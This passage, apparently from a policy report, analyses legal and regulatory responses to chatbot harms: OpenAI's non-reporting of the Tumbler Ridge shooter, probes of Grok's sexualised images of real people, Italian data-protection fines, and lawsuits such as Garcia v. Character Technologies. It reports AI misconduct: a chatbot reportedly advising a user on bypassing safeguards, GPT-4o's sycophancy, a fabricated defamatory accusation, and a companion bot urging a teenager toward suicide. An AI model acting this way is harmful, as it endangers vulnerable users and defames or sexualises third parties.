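O'Leary gave no error rates for OpenAI's real detector, and real cases don't divide neatly into planners and everyone else. Some people fantasise about violence for years and never act, while others have not made up their minds. Still, the example helps to separate the decision to report every flag from the decision to report someone after human review. False alarms explain why OpenAI could not report every flag. But reviewers had already read Van Rootselaar's conversations and banned her, so she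 belonged with the 108 people in the example, not the 10,009. A company can consider each person in such a small group carefully and ask outside experts about the hard cases.

### Would more reports make people safer?

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, written for the legal clinic CIPPIC, Danielle Giansante argues for a legal duty to report. She notes that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals must report patients they believe pose a serious threat. AI companies set their own thresholds for reporting and face no enforceable consequences if they choose badly, which in her view gives them a reason to do nothing.

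The comparison with banks supports a duty to report, but not necessarily to the police. Canadian banks send their reports to a specialised agency, FINTRAC, which analyses them and passes on what seems useful. Health professionals have usually met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have only a transcript, and the user may be writing fiction.

Police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the Tumbler Ridge attack, and officers had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this. A conversation that looked ambiguous to them might have looked much worse to an officer who knew her history. This is probably the best argument for wider reporting, since the police may have evidence that the company lacks.

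Nobody has established whether a report would have prevented the attack, and the same history gives reason to doubt it. Eby has said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the attack, but the attacker's earlier contact with the police and the mental health system had not stopped her. After a report, officers might have visited, found no crime and left.

Geist opposes a legal duty to report. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the user would have been better than banning them, but he would judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. He argues that a duty to watch users and report them at a lower threshold would encourage companies to monitor private conversations more closely and could expose harmless people to police investigations. He also thinks the duty would be hard to limit to chatbots, because the same reasoning applies to emails, text messages and documents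 stored online.

Punishing companies for silence could also make them report too much. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, expects companies faced with vague duties and large penalties to disclose more conversations to the police, according to its opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. Giansante fears the opposite result from the same cause. If the law punishes companies for only one kind of mistake, the harm from the other kind falls on someone else.

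People might also stop asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and a well-made chatbot can calm them and suggest where to go. If users expect a visit from the police, some will keep quiet, including some who would never have hurt anybody. Nobody knows how many. The effect may be modest, since patients still see therapists who have a duty to warn. But a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while a chatbot's limits are usually in a policy that few users read.

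A ban has a similar drawback because it ends the conversation, gives the user no help, and stops the company from seeing what the person does next unless it recognises them on a new account. Banning was the middle option between doing nothing and calling the police, but it offered the public very little protection from someone in Van Rootselaar's position.

Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed a more promising middle option, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police need to know. More people, including some outside the company, would then read private messages, and an emergency would still have to go straight to the police. But most of the objections to wider reporting are about scale, and they apply much less to an expert second opinion on the few cases that worry a company's own reviewers. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy,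 a Canadian research centre, adds a fair warning that reporting is a last resort, used only once harm is close. It wants more effort to go into the chatbot's design.

### Is there a legal duty to warn?

Canada has no law that requires an AI company to tell the police about a dangerous user, and the federal bill now before Parliament would not add that requirement. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Companies would have to publish digital safety plans that set out "the criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury (Geist, 2026). They would also have to publish how many times they notified the police. The words "if any" suggest that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so.

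British Columbia had asked for more than the bill requires. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked a requirement to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In March, Geist had recommended publication instead of compulsory reporting, and the bill largely follows that approach.

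Publication could still put some pressure on companies. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* warns businesses that their published plans could become a roadmap for regulators and class actions. If OpenAI had published its full criteria in 2025, Canadians could have objected to the word "imminent" before anyone died. The bill would also require chatbot companies to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Regulations might eventually define those measures to include calling the police, but nobody has drafted the regulations yet. In its bulletin *Bill C-34* (2026), the law firm Torys expects implementation to take a long time even if the bill passes.

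Meanwhile, a court in California may decide whether OpenAI already had a duty to warn someone. Seven lawsuits by victims' families were before the federal court for the Northern District of California when school staff and students began filing another 30 in early September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The victims and families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

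OpenAI's first defence was that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia. It argued in its motions that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days after that report, on 21 September, British Columbia announced that it was also suing OpenAI in California.

OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn, arguing that it does not share the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts apply the therapist's rule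 to chatbots unchanged, it may help few victims of such attacks, because a person who writes about shooting strangers has not identified anybody.

The lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are evidence that the model's training often worked, although they do not show how many dangerous requests it answered. They also weaken OpenAI's case a little, because they gave the company many reasons to look at her account.

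On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the shooter's ChatGPT conversations and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The motions to dismiss were still pending as of 8 December.

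## What can regulators do, and how long does it take?

Canada had no law that required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The regulators who acted against Grok did have laws to use, though none were written for chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly cover services where people share or search for content. Data protection law covers how companies use personal information, and American consumer law covers unfair or deceptive business practices. A law can therefore apply to a picture that Grok posts on X but not to the same picture when Grok makes it in an app.

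### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Services where users see each other's posts must assess the risk that users will see illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent that, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Some of these duties apply specifically to "priority" illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

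Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and asked how the images had spread so widely. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent X legally binding demands for information the following week, according to Ofcom (2026). If the evidence gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional notice explaining why. X may respond in full, and only then can Ofcom reach a final decision and impose a fine. Ofcom warned in February that such investigations typically take months.

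Ofcom first looked at two sets of duties, one on illegal content and one on protecting children from harmful content such as pornography. In October it set the second aside. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that its staff had found a fault in X's age checks that, under certain conditions, let accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults open age-gated pornography. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children, kept the right to return to the question, and said a narrower case would move faster.

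It's a sensible trade if the rest of the case does move faster. But the only repair Ofcom could point to after nine months was for a fault not directly connected with the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. In early December, nearly 11 months after the investigation began, the case was still open and Ofcom had announced no provisional notice. It had promised another update before the end of the year.

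### Why standalone Grok fell outside the Act

Ofcom's case is against the company that provides X. Ofcom has no equivalent case against xAI over the standalone Grok app and website because of how the Act defines the services it covers.

The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with it and not with each other, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it leaves out much of what the chatbot produces. For example, it generally covers a picture made without searching the internet only if the picture is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

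Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. Suppose a man uses a chatbot's app to turn a colleague's photograph into a picture of her in her underwear. X has duties to limit the picture's spread and take it down if he posts it there, but not if he keeps it on his phone. If the picture is explicit enough to be pornography, the chatbot's company needs effective age checks, but these protect children who might see it and don't help the woman pictured. In February, Ofcom was still deciding whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

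The man may be committing a crime, since creating or requesting such an image without consent became an offence in Britain on 6 February. But prosecuting him does not oblige xAI to change anything. The gap also mattered because the app and website kept generating undressed images of people after the public @Grok account had improved.

### How large a fine, and who pays

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million limit applies to companies with qualifying revenue below £180 million a year. For a firm with £5 million, the maximum fine is more than three and a half years' revenue. For a firm with £20 billion, the maximum is £2 billion.

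These are maximums, and Ofcom's fines have so far been far lower. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, in a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths explained that most of the fines were for small overseas services, some of which had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. A large company usually has assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize, so the poor collection record is weak evidence about whether X would pay.

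For serious and continuing breaches, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

### The interim powers Ofcom lacks

Griffiths went back to the Lords with a list of powers that Ofcom would like, several of which concern court orders. Ofcom can get an order only while a service is in breach, so a site can avoid one by blocking British users when Ofcom takes action against it, then reopen to them later. Ofcom also cannot get an order just because a company has not paid its fine.

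The most important gap for a case like Grok's concerns urgent orders. A court can already make an interim order before an investigation ends, but Ofcom has to show that the company is likely to be breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait. Griffiths wrote that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Ofcom would prefer to have to show only grounds to suspect a breach, urgency and a risk of serious harm.

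Even that would mean going to court, so he also suggested that Parliament let Ofcom directly order a company to take a particular step in an urgent case. With that power, Ofcom might have told X in the first week of January to stop @Grok from editing photographs of real people while it investigated. Under the present law, Ofcom could ask X to do this but had no quick way to force it. Once X announced new restrictions on 14 January, two days after the case opened, it could also have opposed a court application by arguing that any breach was over.

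Blocking X would have cut off millions of people who had never used Grok. Ofcom has said that blocking orders will not be routine because they could harm freedom of expression. An order to switch off one feature for a month would interfere much less, but Ofcom doesn't have the power to make one.

### The European Commission's case

The DSA puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, and the European Commission enforces these duties itself. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal case over Grok and widened a case from December 2023 to cover X's use of Grok to recommend posts.

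The legal question concerns X's management of risk more than any particular picture. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They are also checking whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before it introduced Grok features that could seriously change its risks. This duty may be the easiest to enforce because it depends on whether X sent the report in time.

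The DSA requires X to report on its risks every year. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's first three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because every version of it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. If X can decide for itself to leave out a chatbot in its own menu, the annual assessment is of little use.

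The Commission has punished poor assessments before. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million partly because Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also describes preliminary findings against Meta. The Commission called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". A report that leaves out Grok entirely would be harder to defend than Temu's or Meta's assessment.

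The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The large firm in the British example would face up to £1.2 billion. The small one would face up to £300,000, because the DSA has no equivalent of the British rule that sets the maximum fine at £18 million or more. The Commission can also impose repeated penalties until a company complies, accept binding promises from it, or order interim measures. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission was prepared to consider interim measures if X made no meaningful changes. X had announced its main restrictions 12 days earlier.

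The Commission had also sent X questions about Grok's safeguards on 19 September 2025, after the chatbot's antisemitic posts that July. This was more than three months before the flood of sexualised images, which the questions did not prevent.

Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026, 311 days after it opened, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings on Grok. In preliminary findings, the Commission tells a company what it thinks the company did wrong. The company can then read the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. The DSA sets no deadline for any of these steps.

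Earlier cases suggest how long a decision on Grok might take. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives dates showing that the Temu case took 270 days to reach preliminary findings and 574 to reach a fine. The Commission opened its first case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million 718 days later for its misleading blue check marks and for failing to give proper access to its advertising records and public data. At those speeds, a decision on Grok would come between August 2027 and January 2028. It could take longer, as on 3 December the Commission announced only preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

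A case can continue after a fine. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for the first case only on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). That was more than seven months after the fine and two and a half years after the case opened.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Grok came under the DSA through X, but ChatGPT isn't part of a social network, so on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine". Until then, that category contained only Google Search and Bing. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a hybrid service because it answers people's questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, over three times the threshold for designation. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules that apply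 to designated services, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

Designation gives OpenAI four months to prepare for extra duties, which apply from around the start of 2027. It does not mean that OpenAI did anything wrong. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include illegal content, harm to minors, and harm to users' physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit every year, give approved researchers access to data, and assess new features before launch if they are likely to critically affect those risks.

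Some of this would have been useful when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o. An auditor or an approved researcher might have been able to check the company's explanation. A company that has to write down how its product could harm people's mental health is also more likely to notice that it has never measured sycophancy. OpenAI will be the first to judge whether a model update counts as a new feature with a critical effect on risk, which is still an open question. X's reports show what can go wrong when a company makes the first judgment itself.

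The search engine label is still an odd fit for ChatGPT, since someone who confides in it about suicide is not using a search engine in any ordinary sense. The British Act has a similar problem, because it covers what a chatbot finds on the web but generally not what it says in a private conversation without searching. The Commission's list of risks suggests that it intends to look at the whole product, and it can investigate systems related to a designated service. OpenAI could still dispute which parts of ChatGPT count as the search engine.

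### Data protection and the private pictures

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data whether or not anyone else sees it, so privacy regulators can act on the pictures people made in Grok's app. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version require a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to be open about that use, and to build in suitable protection. The maximum fine under the EU regulation is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

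Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February 2026. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The ICO can therefore examine the part of Grok that Ofcom could not.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its own inquiry on 17 February, in a notice that Malta's regulator, the IDPC, republished as *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026). The inquiry concerns intimate images of Europeans, including children, made through the @Grok account on X. Ireland leads because X has its European base there. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, which consults the others.

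The Irish regulator can move quickly. In August 2024 it went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case was over by September, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It was the first time a lead regulator had used such a power over AI. The case was simpler than the one about images because X could comply by not using the posts, and nobody had to decide whether a filter was good enough.

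### Italy's two fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further against chatbots than any other in Europe. In February 2023 it blocked Replika, an app by the American company Luka that offers users a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. On 10 April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that Luka was fined because it had identified no legal basis for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks although it said minors could not use the app. The Garante also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient more than two years after the block.

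The notice calls this the Garante's final decision, meaning that the authority had finished with the case, but Luka could still challenge the fine in court. It is unclear whether Luka did so or whether it has paid.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI within ten days of the ChatGPT data breach on 20 March 2023. It suspended the order on 11 April on the condition that OpenAI make a list of changes, then began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach to it, training its models without an established legal basis, telling people too little about how it used their data, and launching without age checks.

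A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante had lawfully started the case but should have handed it to Ireland, because there was still no final decision when the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's base in the EU (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). That recognition came on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante began its proceedings. The Garante argued that the one-stop shop applied only to continuing infringements, and that it could still punish those that were complete before the recognition, but the court found no legal basis for that distinction.

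The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says the ruling still amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits for the Garante. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the ruling came out.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes a real loophole. A company under investigation in Italy can set up a base in Ireland and have the case moved there. OpenAI is a weak example of this, though, because it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's emergency order.

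The emergency order achieved more than the fine. Within weeks, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check, and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The Cross-Border Data Forum doubts that OpenAI would have made such changes voluntarily. The Forum knew of no other final decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT, despite investigations in several countries.

### The United States

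On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, announced a general inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It had ordered Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's owner to explain how they had tested the chatbots' safety, how they limited the harm to children and teenagers, and what they told users and parents about the risks (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*).

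The FTC can demand such information without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. To act against a company, it would generally have to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive. Deception is often easier to show, since the agency can compare what a company promised with what it did. This favours companies that publish few safety commitments.

OpenAI and Meta had both announced changes for teenagers earlier that month. OpenAI promised parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, and Meta said it was stopping its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers. These announcements came before the FTC's letters, so the letters can't have caused them, although both companies may have expected an inquiry. They had other reasons to act, including the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents and the Reuters report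 on Meta's rules.

State attorneys general can bring cases under their states' laws. California's attorney general was investigating Grok's images by mid-January 2026, and Oregon and Virginia sued X's owner, SpaceX, that November. Lawsuits are slow, but states can use them to obtain internal documents, as New Mexico did with the messages about Meta's romantic chatbots. A company may also have to defend the same conduct in several states at once, whereas X can settle EU data protection matters with a single office in Dublin.

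### Counting the days

The count below starts on 28 December 2025 for the Grok cases, when X says it became aware of the images, though some users had noticed them earlier. It starts with the data breach for ChatGPT in Italy and with the Garante's block for Replika. The FTC had several reasons for its inquiry, and the count starts with the Raine lawsuit, the latest of the big public warnings. A dash marks a stage without a known date.

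| Regulator and subject | First contact | Formal case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, X | 8 days | 15 days | None after 339 days |
| European Commission, X | Before the images | 29 days | None after 340 days |
| ICO, X and xAI | – | 37 days | – |
| Irish regulator, X | – | 51 days | – |
| California, xAI | – | Within 17 days | – |
| Oregon and Virginia, SpaceX | – | Over 10 months | – |
| Garante, ChatGPT | 10 days (emergency order) | 312 days | Fine after 593 days, annulled after 1,094 |
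| Garante, Replika | Day 0 (block) | – | Fine after 798 days |
| FTC, companion chatbots | 16 days | General inquiry, no accusation | – |

Regulators were fairly quick to start. Ofcom and the Commission both opened formal cases within a month of the scandal, which broke over the new year. But the surge of images had peaked before Ofcom opened its case, and no decision by either regulator in 2027 can take those pictures out of circulation. A late fine does little for the women in the photographs, though it may still make the next company more careful.

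The usual defence of slow cases is that a hasty decision will not survive in court. Ofcom says a fair process helps ensure its decisions "stick". This argument has some merit, because a company may have a good answer to an accusation, and a regulator that is wrong about a chatbot can take a lawful service away from millions of people. In the week the Rome court ruled for OpenAI, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. The judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly considered fault and proportionality.

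In the ChatGPT case, by contrast, the fine was lost because the regulator took too long. On the Rome court's reasoning, the Garante could itself have fined OpenAI if it had reached a decision before 15 February 2024, nearly 11 months after the breach, but it took another eight and a half months. The need for a fair hearing doesn't explain all of the delay over Grok either, since X can't reply to findings it hasn't received. Canada's privacy commissioner published findings on the same images in 2026, while the British and European cases were still open.

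Regulators could also separate stopping the harm from punishing the company. A fine is meant to be final, so the company should see the evidence and respond to it first. An order to switch off a feature for a few weeks is easy to reverse, so a regulator can reasonably issue one on less evidence if the order expires soon and a court can review it. Italy's order against ChatGPT and Ireland's court action over Grok's training data worked roughly this way. Indonesia's block on Grok took 13 days, but it was less targeted because it shut out people who used Grok for homework as well as those who used it to digitally undress strangers.

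The Commission can already order interim measures, and Grok was a good candidate for them. Just after the Commission opened its case, Grok still produced sexualised pictures in response to most of Reuters' test requests. Officials could have repeated those tests in the EU within a few days.

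## When is a company liable for what its chatbot said?

Regulators can fine a company or make it change a product, but the fines rarely go to the people who were hurt. Those people usually have to sue to get compensation. Most who have sued have relied on tort law, the old rules about when one party must pay for harming another. Judges developed these rules for cases about careless advice, false newspaper stories and faulty machines, and are now working out which of these a chatbot resembles.

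### Bad advice from an airline

Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. It told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week, and was still emailing the airline about it the following February.

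Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This required proving that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the page the chatbot linked to had the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

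He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages seem to be C$20 too low because the decision contains two C$10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour.

The Air Canada case is famous but carries little formal weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada never filed the contract terms that it said protected it. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That doubt matters less, because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. Unlike an airline, which can check what its website says about its own fares, OpenAI can't check everything that ChatGPT might say about everyone.

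### A false accusation that the reader doubted

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation, which roughly means telling someone a damaging falsehood about another person.

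Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Tedone, 2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to her order as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl also knew that chatbots make things up and found this answer suspicious.

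Cason's second reason was that OpenAI was not at fault. The ABA Journal reported that she found neither negligence nor "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is. Her third reason was that Walters could not recover damages.

OpenAI's warnings helped it a great deal, partly because Riehl, who read them, didn't believe ChatGPT's answer. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to the disclaimers together with his admission of disbelief. Suppose instead that an employer asks ChatGPT about a job applicant, is falsely told that she has a fraud conviction, believes it and hires someone else. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not protect her from losing the job. She would still have to show that OpenAI had been careless, which is hard when every model makes some mistakes, but two of Cason's three reasons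 would be much weaker.

Moffatt won for similar reasons. Air Canada gave its customer no reason to doubt its chatbot's answer, and the customer spent money because of it. The airline could have added a warning to the chatbot, but that would have meant telling customers not to trust its own help desk.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with characters that are based on fictional people and celebrities or invented by users. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted within a couple of months. He had romantic and sexual exchanges with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them. He left his basketball team and withdrew to his room. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

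His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he loved her and would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he came home right then, the chatbot urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence, and at that stage an American judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (21 May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore decided whether the law would allow Garcia to win if she proved her allegations, not whether they were true.

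#### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government, including the courts. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the company's argument that judges have consistently dismissed suits blaming a suicide or a killing on media companies' speech. The company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than claiming rights for the chatbot.

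Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character.AI could raise its users' free-speech rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters with those in video games and with people on social media, two settings where courts have protected speech. Conway replied that the company had to explain how its characters were similar to these and what made a language model's words expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI.

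The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE has a point, because a chatbot's explanation of an election conveys ideas to the reader whether or not anyone meant them. If such text were never speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. But Conway left open whether the output was speech, and even a ruling that it was might not have ended the case, since Garcia also complained about the app's lack of age checks.

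#### Is an app a product?

A manufacturer can be liable for a design defect, a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, even if the manufacturer was careful. This rule applies to products such as cars and water heaters, but courts generally don't apply it to ideas or words, so a reader can't use it to sue the publisher of a disturbing novel. Character.AI said that its app was a service and that the rule didn't apply.

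Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia complained about its design, but not so far as she complained about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Her design complaints covered the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report a character, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stammering.

Conway's distinction between a chatbot's design and what it expresses is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to the chatbot itself. Garcia alleged that many characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people. Such a statement is both expression and a result of the chatbot's design. A company could therefore defend almost anything a chatbot says as expression, and a claimant could attack the same words by tracing them back to training.

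#### Duty, warnings and Google

Garcia also claimed negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care towards someone you owe a duty. The defendants said they owed Sewell no duty. Florida law seldom makes anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had not. Conway instead found a duty because anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app.

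Garcia also claimed that the company had failed to warn parents. She said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found that sufficient for now. In Florida, such a claim fails if the parent already knew the risk or didn't read an existing warning. Parents whose children started using chatbots after these cases became front-page news may therefore find it harder to win. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

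Google remained in the case too. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google, but the company refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to found Character.AI, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product, and that it had knowingly given Character.AI substantial help by providing specialised computing power.

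#### What the settlement left open

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others about harm to teenagers, and did not publish the terms. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation and a trial about their child's last months. This one also means that no jury will decide whether Character.AI's design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court will review Conway's ruling on speech.

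The payment doesn't settle any of this, even by implication. Companies sometimes pay to end cases they think they would win, because a trial is expensive and makes their internal messages public. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also on Goldman's blog, suggested at the time that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope" or might start litigation that destroys the AI industry, but her case ended too early to tell which.

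### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, usually prevents people from suing a social network over a stranger's post. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

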